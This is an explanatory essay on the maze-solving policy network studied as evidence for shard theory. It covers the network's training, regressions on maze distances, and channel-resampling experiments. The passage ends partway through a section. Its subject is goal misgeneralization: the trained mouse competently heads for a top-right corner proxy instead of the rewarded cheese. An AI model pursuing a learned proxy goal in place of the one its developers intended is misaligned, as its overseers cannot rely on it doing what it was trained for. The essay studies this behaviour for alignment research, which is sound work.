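# The cheese-seeking maze network as evidence for shard theory

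## The maze, the network and what shard theory calls a shard

The cheese-seeking maze network is an artificial neural network that steers a cartoon mouse through pictures of mazes. Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained it and a family of related networks by rewarding them whenever the mouse reached a piece of cheese (*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2021). In training, the cheese was always in or near the top-right corner. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the mouse often went to the corner anyway.

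Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, then examined the inside of one of these networks. They reported that it has more than one goal, that the layout of the maze affects which one it pursues, and that changing a few numbers inside the network can send the mouse somewhere else. Alexander Turner, who proposed and supervised the project, is one of the two originators of shard theory, an account of how learning from reward produces values in people and perhaps goals in machines. According to the theory, a trained agent contains many separate influences on its decisions, each formed by past reward and stronger in some situations than in others. A mouse that sometimes heads for cheese and sometimes for a corner looks like a small example of this.

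### How the mouse learned

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent acts in an environment, which occasionally returns a number called the reward. A training algorithm adjusts the agent to make the behavior that led to reward more likely. The agent in the maze is a policy network, a neural network that takes in a picture of the maze and gives a probability for each possible move. Each move is chosen at random according to those probabilities.

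Langosco and colleagues used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard training method from 2017. PPO pairs the policy, or actor, with a critic, a second output that estimates how much reward is still to come from the present position. The mouse plays for a while, and the algorithm then compares what followed each move with the critic's estimate. The gap between the two is the advantage A of the move. Write π(a | s) for the probability that the network gave to move a in situation s, and θ for the network's weights, the adjustable numbers that fix what it computes. In its simplest form the update is

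Δθ ∝ A · ∇θ log π(a | s)

If a move turned out better than the critic's estimate, the weights shift to make it more probable in that situation, and if it turned out worse, they shift the other way. PPO discourages any one round of updates from changing the probabilities much. The weights that most affect the move's probability change the most, which is what people mean when they say that reward strengthens the computations that led to it.

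The critic also helps the network learn when the cheese is far away. The cheese may be a hundred moves away, and the first ninety-nine bring no reward. But the critic learns to give a high value to squares next to the cheese, then to the squares next to those, so a step from a lower-valued square to a higher-valued one gets credit even when the cheese is out of reach. Later reward also counts for slightly less. Langosco and colleagues set the discount at 0.999 per step, so a reward of 10 is worth about 9.8 when it is twenty steps away and about 9.05 when it is a hundred steps away. The discounted reward therefore favours short paths, and it doesn't depend on how close the cheese looks in the picture.

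The mazes come from Procgen, a set of arcade-like games in which a program generates each level. Each maze sits on a 25×25 grid, but many mazes are smaller, down to 3×3, and walls fill the rest of the grid. The mazes have no loops, so exactly one direct path connects any two open squares. The mouse starts at the bottom left and can step up, down, left or right, or stay put. Reaching the cheese gives a reward of +10 and ends the episode. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a replication of a related experiment in the same mazes, reports that this is the only reward, that episodes time out after 500 steps, and that background textures vary between levels.

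In ordinary Procgen mazes the cheese can be anywhere. Langosco and colleagues confined it to the top-right n×n squares of the maze during training, following an idea from the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) rebuilds this setup with a simpler maze generator. Langosco's team trained one network for each n from 1 to 15, with the cheese on a random open square of the region. Each network trained on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps. Mini and colleagues mainly studied the network trained with the 5×5 region.

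### From picture to move

The network takes as input a 64×64 colour picture of the whole maze, in which each maze square is about two and a half pixels wide. The design follows the 2018 IMPALA architecture with its memory component removed, so the action probabilities depend only on the current picture.

Most of the network consists of convolutions. A convolution slides a small filter across a grid of numbers and does the same calculation at each position. For example, in a toy 3×3 picture with cheese at the bottom left and a wall in the centre, a filter that responds to yellow produces a 3×3 grid with a 1 at the bottom left and 0 elsewhere. A filter that responds to the colour of walls produces a grid with a 1 in the centre and 0 elsewhere. Each of these grids is a channel, and each number in it is an activation. If the cheese moves to the top right, the 1 in the first channel moves with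 it and the second channel stays the same. The filters' weights are fixed once training ends, whereas the network computes new activations for every picture. An experimenter can therefore put a 1 somewhere else in the first channel, without changing the weights, and see how the later layers respond to a cheese signal where there is no cheese.

Training produced the channels in the real network. Nobody assigned them meanings, and most do not have one as simple as "yellow" or "wall".

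The network has three IMPALA blocks in sequence. Each starts with a convolution and a pooling step that halves the width and height of the grids, which shrink from 64 to 32 to 16 to 8 over the three blocks. Each IMPALA block then has two residual blocks. A residual block performs two convolutions, sets negative numbers to zero before each, and adds the result to its own input. Each IMPALA block therefore has five convolutions, and the network has fifteen. After the last block, the network flattens the grids into one list and passes it through a linear layer, which feeds two outputs, the policy's move probabilities and the critic's estimate of value. The network has about 3.5 million weights.

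Mini and colleagues made most of their edits at the end of the first residual block inside the second IMPALA block, after eight of the network's convolutions and before the other seven. The activations there form 128 channels of 16×16, or 32,768 numbers. The grids keep the layout of the maze, with one cell covering about one and a half maze squares in each direction, so each number corresponds to a spot in the maze. In the last block the grids are only 8×8, and the flattening after it removes the spatial layout.

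To show what the mouse would do, the team drew arrow maps by placing the mouse on each open square of a maze in turn, running the network, and drawing an arrow on that square. The arrow's horizontal part is the probability of moving right minus that of moving left, and its vertical part is the probability of moving up minus that of moving down. If the network gives 0.6 to right, 0.1 to left, 0.2 to up, 0.05 to down and 0.05 to staying put, the arrow runs 0.5 to the right and 0.15 upward. Because the network has no memory, the move probabilities at every square together describe everything the mouse might do in that maze, whereas a single recorded run shows only one sequence of random draws. The arrows leave out some of this information, because a square gets no arrow if left and right each have probability 0.5 or if the mouse is certain to stay put.

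### When the cheese moves

When the cheese is outside the 5×5 region, the mouse goes to it in some mazes, and in others passes the turning and carries on toward the top right. In some mazes it reaches neither the cheese nor the corner and settles well short of the corner, so "cheese or corner" is a useful simplification. Arrow maps often show both tendencies in a single maze, with arrows near the cheese leading to it and arrows elsewhere following a path up and to the right.

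Langosco and colleagues call this kind of failure goal misgeneralization, a term Rohin Shah proposed. In unfamiliar situations, the agent keeps its skills but competently pursues a goal other than the one training was meant to instil. When the cheese moves, the mouse still finds its way through a maze it has never seen, but it goes to the wrong place. Langosco and colleagues identify two necessary conditions for this. Training has to be varied enough to teach a general skill, since otherwise the agent just memorizes sequences of moves. There also has to be a proxy, something that correlates with reward in training but not later. Here the proxy is the top-right corner. With n = 1, the cheese is always in that corner during training, and the mouse learns to ignore the cheese. At 5×5, the corner only narrows the search, so the network has to make some use of the cheese's location to collect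 the reward quickly.

The phrase "pursues a goal" is slippery, and Langosco and colleagues tried to pin it down. Take a trajectory τ, a record of situations and moves. One can explain it as the work of an agent that pursues some reward function R, or as the output of a device d, a fixed rule that turns each observation into a move. Averaging over all candidates of each type, with prior weights η, gives two probabilities:

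p_agent(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) · η(R)

p_device(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) · η(d)

Goal misgeneralization has occurred if reward in the new setting is low but p_agent(τ) is, on average, larger than p_device(τ). Langosco and colleagues tested this on artificial trajectories in an empty 20×20 grid. For a policy that walks to the goal's former location, the negative log-probability was 14.1 under the agent explanation and 30 under the device explanation, which makes an agent almost certain. For a policy that had memorized one route and wandered at random until it reached that route, the values were 72 and 69, and the probability of an agent was about 0.07. Nobody computed these numbers for the mouse. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that the calculation soon becomes intractable in larger environments.

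Mini and colleagues chose the 5×5 network because it misgeneralizes, it is big enough to be hard for a person to understand, and mazes are easy to draw. Not all the related networks share its mixed behaviour; those with n = 1 and n = 2 never went for cheese outside the top-right 5×5 squares. Starting with an interesting network is sensible, but a single example shows only that training can produce two visible tendencies in one network, not how often it does.

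The mazes have no loops, so there is only one path from the mouse's start to the cheese and one from the start to the top-right corner. The two paths begin together and split at the decision square. One move from that square leads to the cheese and another to the corner, so the network's move probabilities there measure the balance between the two tendencies. Some mazes have no decision square because the cheese lies on the way to the corner. A mouse that reaches the cheese in one of those mazes could have been heading for either, and Mini and colleagues left such mazes out of their statistics.

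### What a shard is

Quintin Pope and Turner set out shard theory in a 2022 essay on the AI Alignment Forum about how people come to value things. Turner was then a postdoctoral researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI). CHAI's short summary, *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), describes shards as "contextually activated influences on decision-making" formed by reinforcement events. In its example of friendship, a friend smiles, the brain's reward centre responds, and the thoughts that came just before, such as deciding to visit or telling a joke, become more likely in similar company.

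Pope and Turner's running example is a baby with a pouch of juice. Tasting sugar activates the baby's innate reward circuit. The baby may take its first sip by luck, but the reward strengthens whatever thoughts and movements came just before it, so the baby is more likely to reach for the next pouch it sees. Further sips in other settings strengthen other responses. Pope and Turner call all these responses together the juice-shard, and a component of it, such as "grab the pouch if it is in front of me", a subshard. An older child has a model of the world and can plan. The juice-shard then "bids" for plans that the child expects to end in juice, other shards bid for other plans, and the competition determines what the child does. The word "shard" is deliberately broader than "value", since many people have a doughnut-shard but few would list doughnuts among their values.

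In the maze, the +10 reward takes the place of the sugar, and PPO takes the place of the brain's way of assigning credit. The network received reward only in the top-right region, so an influence toward cheese should be strongest when the cheese is there. A separate influence toward that region is also likely, because going there so often came before reward. Turner, who posts on the forum as TurnTrout, had the team write down forecasts before the experiments.

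It is less clear whether a mere reflex would count as a shard. If training had taught the mouse to turn right at every junction, that habit would meet the short definition, because it would influence decisions, be activated by junctions and have been formed by reward. But it would not be directed toward any outcome. In the juice example, the parts of the bundle belong together because they steer the baby toward juice. The theory's proponents also use a fuller wording that includes this direction, but with a hedge. It defines shards as computations that past reinforcement shaped and that often steer toward whatever reinforced them. Leon Lang's distillation, *Disentangling Shard Theory into Atomic Claims*, defines a shard, roughly, as a bundle of computations that particular contexts activate and that once helped the agent get to reward, and Lang points out that they need not still do so. So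 a reflex can be part of a shard, but the bundle is more than a collection of reflexes because it is directed toward an outcome, which the short definition leaves out.

People who like the theory acknowledge this looseness. David Udell's overview, *Shard Theory*, calls it a research program. Lang finds the definition very broad when applied to ordinary reinforcement learning, and has trouble deriving predictions from it that are both non-obvious and falsifiable. When a critic on the forum urged Turner to define terms and formalize claims, Turner agreed that the theory as a whole needed more precision and said this was the reason for starting the maze project.

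### Three tests

Even so, the definition and the juice example together make three claims that someone can check on a trained network.

The first is contextual activation, which means that the influence must be predictably strong in some situations and weak in others. Any useful policy network gives different moves for different pictures, so some dependence on context is not enough. A few features of the situation, fixed in advance, must predict the strength of the influence in cases the observer has not yet looked at. Shard theory also expects the influence to be strongest in situations that resemble those where reward strengthened it. Defenders of the theory illustrate this with the experiments in which people obeyed cruel orders from an authoritative man in a lab coat. They argue that a lifetime of reinforcement attached deference to figures like that, and that it would count against the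 theory if people were unusually deferential around chihuahuas. For the mouse, the evidence would be a rule that uses the geometry of the maze to predict, on new mazes, which way it turns at the decision square, and that does better than always guessing the more common outcome.

The next feature is an outcome-directed effect, where the influence pushes behaviour toward a particular end across different layouts, by whatever moves each layout requires. This is close to the contrast between agent and device that Langosco and colleagues drew. Reaching cheese in new mazes is some evidence of such an effect, since a memorized route would fail there. The evidence is weaker when the cheese is near the top right, where a habit of going up and right would often reach it. Lang describes an alternative that is harder to rule out. Training could build up a large stock of local habits backward from the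 reward, each sensible in its own kind of spot, with no computation about the final result. From outside, enough of these habits would resemble a goal, but examining the network's activations helps to tell the two apart. If some activations carry the position of the cheese and an experimenter changes them to indicate another square, a mouse with a cheese-directed influence should go to the new square, turning left where the path turns left, whereas a mouse that runs on corridor habits should carry on as before or become confused. Even a clean success would leave open whether the network plans in anything like the way the older child does.

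The last is reinforcement origin, which means that the influence exists because particular rewarded events strengthened it. Dissecting the finished network can't establish this. A convolutional network might respond to a small yellow patch on a dark corridor because the patch stands out, whatever the reward was for. Testing the claim requires changing which events bring reward, keeping the rest of training the same, and seeing whether the influence changes to match. The fifteen networks partly provide this comparison, since they differ mainly in where the cheese lay. Reward also reaches the policy through the critic, which can be wrong, and the policy can learn a habit that differs from what the critic favours. In CoinRun, another Procgen game, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a coin that always lay against the wall at the right-hand end of the level, then made that wall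 passable. The critic gave its highest values to positions just before the wall, where the coin had been, but the agent ran on through the wall in all 114 trials.

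## When the mouse goes for the cheese and when it does not

Mini and colleagues watched recordings of the mouse in mazes with the cheese outside the training region, and got the impression that the layout of the maze decided whether it went to the cheese or the corner. The mouse seemed to take the cheese more often when the cheese was close by, and also when it was close to the top-right corner. Recordings are easy to over-read, so the researchers tried to predict the outcome of each run from measurements of the maze. In April 2023, Peli Grietzer and Alex Turner published a fuller account of the statistics on the Alignment Forum, with more of the checks and doubts.

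### Ten thousand mazes

The team drew 10,000 random seeds, the numbers from which Procgen builds its mazes, and recorded one run of the mouse in each maze. They discarded mazes without a decision square. They also discarded mazes with the cheese in the top-right 5×5 squares, because they wanted to study unfamiliar situations and because cheese there is probably only a few steps from the decision square. They then checked whether the mouse reached the cheese in each of the remaining 5,239 runs.

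The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of the mazes, so a rule that predicts the outcome from the maze has to be right more often than that to beat guessing "cheese" every time.

The team used logistic regression, a standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome from measured quantities. It multiplies each quantity x by a coefficient b, adds the products to a constant called the intercept, and turns the total z into a probability:

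z = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

P(cheese) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A total of 0 gives a probability of one half, a total of 2 gives 0.88 and a total of −2 gives 0.12. Fitting the model means finding the coefficients that make the recorded outcomes most probable. If the coefficient on a distance is negative, a greater distance lowers the predicted chance that the mouse reaches the cheese. The team added an L1 penalty, which grows with the total size of the coefficients and tends to push useless ones to zero. They fitted each model on 80% of the mazes, measured its accuracy on the other 20%, and averaged the results over many random splits.

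They tried eleven measurements. Ten were distances between pairs of landmarks (the cheese, the decision square, the top-right square and the top-right 5×5 region). They measured five pairs, each in a straight line and in steps along the path through the maze. The eleventh was the distance of the cheese from the bottom-left corner of the 25×25 game grid, a crude measure of closeness to the top right. Six of the eleven beat the baseline on their own.

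| Distance | Accuracy on its own |
|---|---|
| Cheese to top-right 5×5 region, straight line | 77.5% |
| Cheese to top-right square, straight line | 77.3% |
| Cheese to decision square, straight line | 76.1% |
| Cheese to decision square, steps | 75.4% |
| Cheese to top-right 5×5 region, steps | 73.5% |
| Cheese to top-right square, steps | 73.2% |

All six have negative coefficients. The other five scored between 70.8% and 71.3%, slightly worse than always guessing "cheese". Four of those five are distances from the decision square to the top right, so the position of the fork alone does not help.

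### The three-distance model

Mini and colleagues built their main model from three of the six features. The *corner distance* is the length of the straight line from the cheese to the top-right square. The *step distance* is the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese, and the *straight-line distance* is the length of the straight line between those two squares. The model predicts 82.4% of outcomes correctly.

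| Distance | Coefficient | Accuracy if the model leaves it out |
|---|---|---|
| Corner distance | −1.405 | 75.9% |
| Step distance | −0.577 | 81.9% |
| Straight-line distance | −0.516 | 81.7% |

The intercept is 1.355. The negative signs mean that the mouse is less likely to reach cheese that is farther from the corner, more steps from the fork, or farther from the fork in a straight line, in each case with the other two distances held fixed.

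The sizes of the coefficients are harder to interpret than their signs. They cannot be effects per maze square, because at −1.405 per square, the mouse would have a predicted chance below 1% of reaching cheese five squares from the corner, and it does far better than that. If the team rescaled each distance in the usual way, to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then the model predicts a 79% chance that the mouse reaches the cheese in a maze where all three distances are average. Increasing just one distance by one standard deviation lowers that chance to 49% for the cheese's distance from the corner, 69% for step distance, and 70% for straight-line distance. Mini and colleagues warn against relying on these sizes and ask readers to look at the signs and how stable they are.

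The model cuts the share of wrong predictions from 28.6% to 17.6%. No model could eliminate these errors, because the mouse draws its moves at random and the data contain only one run per maze.

The team's chosen outcome also has two drawbacks. Runs that miss the cheese include those in which the mouse settled short of the corner, so the model separates reaching the cheese from every other result, rather than from reaching the corner alone. A mouse can also reach the cheese by accident. Langosco and colleagues worried about this in CoinRun and estimated how often an agent that ignored the coin would bump into it anyway, but the maze statistics include no such estimate. A mouse that wanders near the corner for the rest of a long run may well stumble on cheese a few squares away, which would inflate the effect of the cheese's distance from the corner.

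Maze size is another possible confound. In a comment under their first post, Mini and colleagues plotted how often the mouse found the cheese against the cheese's position relative to the top-right corner. The mouse always found cheese in the old training region, and the rate fell nonlinearly with distance from the corner. But only large mazes have room for cheese far from the corner, and maze size was not among the eleven measurements. Size does not seem to be the main driver, because the distance from the decision square to the corner should also tend to grow with the maze, and that distance does not predict the outcome on its own.

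### Steps and straight lines

In an open field, a place that looks close is also quick to reach, but in a maze, walls can make the path to it much longer. Suppose the cheese is two squares to the right of the decision square, with a wall in between, and the path to it goes six squares up, two across and six down. The straight-line distance is 2 and the step distance is 14. If the cheese is instead at the far end of a straight corridor 14 squares long, both distances are 14.

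An agent that cares about reward and discounts delay should treat these two cheeses alike, as long as everything else is equal. Say that it gives the cheese a fixed value C and the corner a fixed value K, and that each step multiplies the value of a future reward by γ. If the cheese is a steps from the fork and the corner is b steps away, it compares

γ^a · C with γ^b · K

and straight lines appear nowhere in the comparison. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* describes the best policy for its own version of the maze in the same terms, as one that follows a shortest path through the layout to the cheese.

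The coefficient of −0.516 on straight-line distance mattered so much to the team because it suggests that the mouse responds to how near the cheese looks. If two cheeses are the same number of steps away and equally far from the corner, the mouse is more likely to go for the one closer in a straight line. Mini and colleagues call the pursuit of cheese "perceptually activated". Being closer doesn't make the cheese more visible, because every image the network receives shows the whole maze.

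Grietzer and Turner offer an explanation from shard theory. When the mouse clearly headed for cheese during training, the cheese was nearly always close to both the mouse and the top-right corner, so reward strengthened cheese-seeking under those conditions. If training does not settle which kind of closeness counts, the network may have learned to respond to several kinds, and cheese would gradually influence the mouse less as new mazes looked less like the training mazes.

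A simpler possible explanation is that the network's architecture produces the straight-line effect by itself, whatever the history of reward. Convolutions pass information only a short way across the grid at each layer. Mini and colleagues note in the first post that cheese in one corner of the picture can affect only the nearby activations halfway through the network. Cheese close to the mouse in a straight line therefore has more layers in which to influence what the network computes about the mouse's surroundings. If so, the effect would still be evidence for contextual activation, but it would be little evidence of where the influence came from.

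### Telling the distances apart

It is difficult to tell whether straight-line distance has an effect separate from that of step distance, because the two are strongly correlated across the mazes (.886, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship).

If the step distance were always 1.5 times the straight-line distance, a model with coefficients of −1 on steps and 0 on straight-line distance would make the same predictions as one with 0 and −1.5. So would a model with −2 and +1.5, which appears to show that the mouse prefers cheese that is farther away in a straight line. Real mazes are not this extreme, but the more strongly two predictors are correlated, the less their separate coefficients mean. Dan Braun, a reader of the first post, raised this problem in the comments and warned that even the signs could be misleading.

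Statisticians measure the effect of correlated predictors with the variance inflation factor, 1 / (1 − R²), where R² is the share of the variation in one predictor that the others account for. A correlation of .886 between step distance and straight-line distance gives an R² of about 0.785 and a factor of about 4.65. Grietzer and Turner report factors of 4.64 for step distance and 4.66 for straight-line distance, just over the usual warning level of 4. The uncertainty about each coefficient is therefore a little more than twice what it would be if the two distances were unrelated. The corner distance has a factor of 1.05, so it is nearly independent of both.

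A statistician friend advised them to add and drop variables and see which coefficients changed sign. They first fitted all six successful distances together over 2,000 random splits, and this model reached 84.1% accuracy. The three distances in the main model kept their negative signs throughout, with average coefficients of −2.522 for corner distance, −1.200 for step distance and −0.523 for straight-line distance. (The paper prints the last of these without its minus sign, which contradicts its text.) The other three coefficients were not clearly negative. The coefficient was +1.142 for the steps from the cheese to the top-right square, +0.282 for the straight-line distance from the cheese to the 5×5 region, and near zero for the steps from the cheese to that region.

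They then fitted models on 200 random subsets of the variables. The coefficients for step distance and straight-line distance never changed sign. The paper reports that the coefficient for corner distance never did either, while the April post says it did a few times. A few flips would not be surprising, because the straight-line distances from the cheese to the top-right square and to the 5×5 region are almost the same measurement. Their variance inflation factors are about 108 in the six-variable model, so a model that includes both can divide the weight between them almost arbitrarily.

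These checks are weaker than the numbers 2,000 and 200 suggest. Every split draws on the same 5,239 mazes, and any two training sets share about 80% of their mazes. A coefficient that keeps its sign over 2,000 such splits is stable against small changes in the sample, but any chance patterns in the sample are present in nearly every split. Grietzer and Turner acknowledge that the procedure is not rigorous, and say their consultant knew of no rigorous method that would be quick to apply.

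Removing the corner distance from the regression lowers accuracy from 82.4% to 75.9%. The corner distance alone gives 77.3%, so the cheese's distance from the fork adds about five points. Either measure of that distance provides nearly all of the gain. Removing straight-line distance lowers accuracy by 0.7 points, or about 37 of the 5,239 mazes, and removing step distance lowers it by 0.5. Grietzer and Turner count these similar losses as evidence for the straight-line effect, since they were already confident about steps. But they could equally count against it, because each distance can stand in for the other and the regression gives little indication of which one the network uses.

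The team also ran a fresh batch of 10,000 mazes. Most results held, including the ranking of the variables and the pattern of sign changes, but leaving straight-line distance out of the three-distance model no longer made the model any worse. Grietzer and Turner call this their biggest source of doubt about the straight-line effect. They suspect the effect would show up more clearly in the network's move probabilities around the fork than in whether the mouse eventually arrives, but they did not collect those probabilities. The paper still lists the effect among its main results, though Turner wrote in April that he would no longer have made it a headline. The same regression on the other networks gives no firmer support, with coefficients of zero for straight-line distance in several of them.

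### Mazes with one distance changed

An experimenter can avoid the correlation by editing a maze so that only one distance changes. Grietzer and Turner did this by hand, moving walls to lengthen the path from the fork to the cheese while keeping every straight-line distance the same. They then looked at the network's move probabilities at the decision square. In their experience, the longer path reliably made a first step toward the cheese less likely. The paper shows one such pair of mazes, and their arrow maps differ greatly.

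These edits also deal with a flaw in the regression. A mouse that has to make thirty correct random draws in a row is less likely to reach the cheese than one that has to make five, even if both are equally keen on it, and the regression cannot distinguish this effect from a change in preference. The probability of the first move at the fork does not depend on how many draws come later, so if it falls as the path gets longer, the network's choice has changed.

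On corner distance, the team also reports extensive experience with edits, and the first post compares two mazes. In one, the mouse makes a four-square detour on its way to the corner to get the cheese. In the other, where the cheese is farther from the corner, it won't go two squares out of its way. If only the length of the detour mattered, the mouse should do the reverse. The mazes differ in many ways at once, so the comparison illustrates the effect of corner distance but isn't a controlled test of it.

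Few edits tested straight-line distance, because such edits are harder to make, and their results were mixed. Moving a wall can lengthen the path to the cheese while the cheese and the fork stay in place. Changing the straight-line distance means moving the cheese or the fork, which usually also changes the distance to the corner or the number of steps. *Exploring Shard-like Behavior* (2024) later tested a maze with no walls and found that cheese changes the mouse's moves only when the mouse is near it. Without walls, though, the number of steps and the straight-line distance are nearly equivalent, so this result does little to show which one matters.

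Without the maze edits, step distance and the other predictor would be interchangeable. But this evidence is limited, because the team did not report how many mazes they edited or how often the effect failed, and the people who picked the mazes already expected the result.

### The fourth distance

The first post, from March 2023, reported a different accuracy, 83.3% against a baseline of 69.1%, using four distances. For that analysis the team fitted the model on runs from 8,000 mazes and checked it on 2,000 others, whereas the paper used a new set of runs and averaged over repeated splits. A baseline from a single set of one or two thousand mazes can easily be off by a percentage point or more, which may fully explain the gap between 69.1% and the paper's 71.4%. The paper also discarded mazes with cheese in the training region, but the mouse nearly always gets the cheese in those, so this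 should have lowered the baseline rather than raised it.

The team also selected variables differently. In March they kept a distance if removing it made the predictions noticeably worse, and four passed. Three are the ones in the paper, and the fourth was the straight-line distance from the decision square to the top-right 5×5 region. Its coefficient was +1.326, so a greater distance made the mouse more likely to go for the cheese. They had expected the opposite, since a decision square far from the region looks less like training, and they wrote that they were confused. Used alone, the distance had the negative sign they expected. In April, Grietzer and Turner concluded that its effect was a statistical artifact and left the variable out. Their reasons were that variables like this predict well only when their signs have flipped, that the gains from several of them do not add up, and that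 the effects match no intuitive mechanism.

There is more reason to leave the effect out of a headline than to call it an artifact. One commenter on the first post pointed out a simple mechanism for it. If a long walk to the cheese makes the mouse less likely to go there, a long walk to the corner should make it less likely to go to the corner, and so more likely to go to the cheese.

The April results fit this reading better than they first appear to. Because the mazes have no loops, the path from the cheese to the corner always runs through the decision square, so its length is the steps from cheese to decision square plus the steps from decision square to corner. When Grietzer and Turner added this length to the three-distance model, accuracy rose to 84.1% and the new variable had a coefficient of +1.099. The model already contained the steps from cheese to decision square, so this amounts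 to a positive weight on the steps from decision square to corner. When they also added the straight-line distance from the decision square to the 5×5 region, that variable had a coefficient of +1.239, and the coefficient on the steps from cheese to corner fell to +0.038. This is what one would expect if both variables were measuring how far the corner is from the decision square.

A change of sign is also weak evidence that an effect is an artifact. In large mazes, both the fork and the cheese tend to be far from the corner. Taken alone, a distant fork would then go with less cheese-seeking simply because the cheese is distant too, and the opposite effect can appear once the statistical model holds the position of the cheese fixed. Rejecting every variable whose sign changes would discard a real influence of this kind. Adding the number of steps from cheese to corner improved accuracy by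 1.7 points, more than twice what the straight-line distance contributes. Grietzer and Turner describe no edits that change only the distance from fork to corner, so whether that distance influences the mouse remains an open question. The answer matters for simple utility-function accounts of the mouse, which need the distance to the corner to have an effect.

### From context to goals

The mouse's behavior shows contextual activation in its basic form. A few measurements of a maze predict what the mouse will do in held-out mazes, eleven points better than the best constant guess. The team chose these measurements after watching recordings and screening eleven candidates, but a second batch of mazes confirmed the broad pattern. The influence of corner distance has the best statistical support, and it fits the expectation that cheese-seeking should be strongest where reward used to arrive.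 The evidence for the influence of step distance comes mainly from the edits. The evidence for straight-line distance is weak and failed to replicate once, so its influence remains in doubt.

Mini and colleagues argue that if features of the maze predict which goal the network pursues, then context selects the goal and the choice is not random. That rules out a mouse that chooses at random at every fork, but it does not establish that the network contains two goals to choose between.

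A mouse with only one aim, to go wherever reward is most likely, could produce the same regression. Training might have given it a strong expectation that the top right is a good place, and it might detect cheese unreliably when the cheese is far from the fork or in an unusual part of the maze. It would then go to the cheese when it detected the cheese, and to the top right otherwise. Its behaviour would depend on the same distances with the same signs, but the context would be changing what it detects and not its aim. A commenter on the first post similarly asked whether one of the network's channels was part of a motivation to seek cheese or just recorded where the cheese was.

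Langosco and colleagues also allow that other objectives could explain their agents' behaviour. A CoinRun agent that seems to have learned to move right, for example, might be heading for a tall wall, and they ran further experiments to decide between the two explanations. There is evidence that the maze network uses some of the same machinery to go to the cheese and to go to the top right. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy* (2023) found that channels in the network's last convolutional layer act as signals to go up, right, down or left. These signals lead to the cheese when it is in the training region, but often lead to the top right when it is elsewhere.

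The network may also have more than two goals. Mini and colleagues at first dismissed mazes where the mouse stops well short of the corner as exceptions, but later decided that this was a mistake and that the network's goals are richer than cheese plus corner. The regression cannot show how many goals there are, because it records only whether the mouse reached the cheese. To find out whether anything in the network is directed at the cheese, an experimenter has to keep the maze the same and change the activations.

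## The channels that follow the cheese, and steering the mouse by editing them

Mini and colleagues began changing the network's activations before they knew what any single channel did. They subtracted the cheese vector, which is the difference between activations halfway through the network with and without cheese in the maze, and the mouse mostly stopped going for the cheese. The result showed that these activations affected cheese-seeking, but not which of the vector's 32,768 numbers mattered.

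### Channel 55 and ten others

Two tools helped them narrow it down. Ulisse Mini built an editor for moving walls and cheese around a maze by hand, and Turner built a display that redraws the activations whenever the maze changes. Grietzer went through the channels that the cheese vector affects. In channel 55 he saw positive values, usually around 0.6, where the cheese was and negative values, usually around −0.2, elsewhere. When the cheese moves to the left of the maze, the positive patch moves to the left of the channel's grid.

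Grietzer then set channel 55 to zero and compared arrow maps for dozens of mazes. The pull toward the cheese was reliably a little weaker, and he saw no other effect on the mouse's behavior. Mini and colleagues wondered whether they had found a cheese subshard. The small effect also shows that channel 55 is at most one of several routes by which the network gets the cheese's position, since zeroing the only route would have ended cheese-seeking.

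Grietzer and Turner next looked through all 128 channels at this layer and picked out eleven whose positive values visibly follow the cheese. These cheese-tracking channels are 7, 8, 42, 44, 55, 77, 82, 88, 89, 99 and 113. Grietzer and Turner chose them by eye, without a numerical score or cut-off, so the list may be incomplete. A channel could carry the cheese's position as a dip in its values, or several channels could carry it jointly, and neither pattern would stand out when viewing one channel at a time.

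It is not very surprising that these patches follow the cheese, because a convolutional channel that responds to cheese in one part of the maze will tend to respond to it in the others. The network also had to detect the cheese somehow to collect its reward. The team needed to find out whether the later layers use these eleven channels to choose moves, and whether the channels affect the moves in any way other than through the position of the cheese.

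### Borrowing values from another maze

To test this, the team used resampling, which replaces some of the network's internal values with the values it computes on a different maze. The idea came from causal scrubbing, a method Lawrence Chan and colleagues described in 2022. If one part of a network depends on only one feature of the input, changing every other feature for that part should leave the output the same.

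The hypothesis was that the eleven channels affect the mouse's moves only through the cheese's position in the picture, and that everything else, such as the layout of the walls, affects the moves through the other 117 channels. To test it on a given maze, the team generated a second maze with the cheese in the same place and everything else different, ran the network on it, and saved the values of the eleven channels. They then placed the mouse on each open square of the first maze in turn and ran the network again, overwriting the eleven channels with the saved values before the later layers could use them. If the hypothesis is right, the mouse should move as it does without the overwriting. The team then repeated the procedure with a second maze whose cheese was somewhere else, which should make the mouse behave as though its own cheese had moved.

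The results look much the same in individual mazes. Mini and colleagues show arrow maps that barely change when the saved values come from a maze with cheese in the same place. When the values come from a maze with cheese near the top-right corner, the mouse heads for that spot, although there is no cheese there. When they come from a maze with cheese at the bottom right, the mouse usually goes to the top right instead. It also often ignores real cheese that is far from the top-right corner.

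For the October 2023 paper, the team replaced the eleven channels' values with values from another maze and checked whether the network's most probable move at the decision square changed. Across 200 mazes, it changed in 40% of cases when the other maze had cheese in a different place, and in 11% when the cheese was in the same place. Chance could not plausibly produce a gap that wide with samples of this size, so the eleven channels carry the position of the cheese, and the network uses it to choose a branch.

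The 40% should be judged against a maximum well below 100%, because the mouse was already ignoring the cheese in some mazes, and changing the cheese position that the later layers receive will often make no difference there. In the regression data, the mouse reached the cheese about seven times in ten. If the eleven channels were the only source of the cheese's position, one might expect most of those choices to flip, but fewer did. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different samples and measures, but it suggests that other channels also carry the position.

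Under the strict hypothesis, the 11% should be zero. Mini and colleagues conclude that the eleven channels also affect the mouse weakly through something other than the cheese. Some of these changes may be harmless. If the network gives one branch a probability of 0.48 and the other 0.47, a tiny disturbance is enough to change which is more likely.

### The weaker set of numbers

The first post, from March 2023, used a different measure, and the result was much less clear. Here the team averaged over every open square in a maze, and then over 30 mazes. At each square they compared the move probabilities before and after resampling by their total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences:

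TV = ½ · Σ |p(a) − q(a)|

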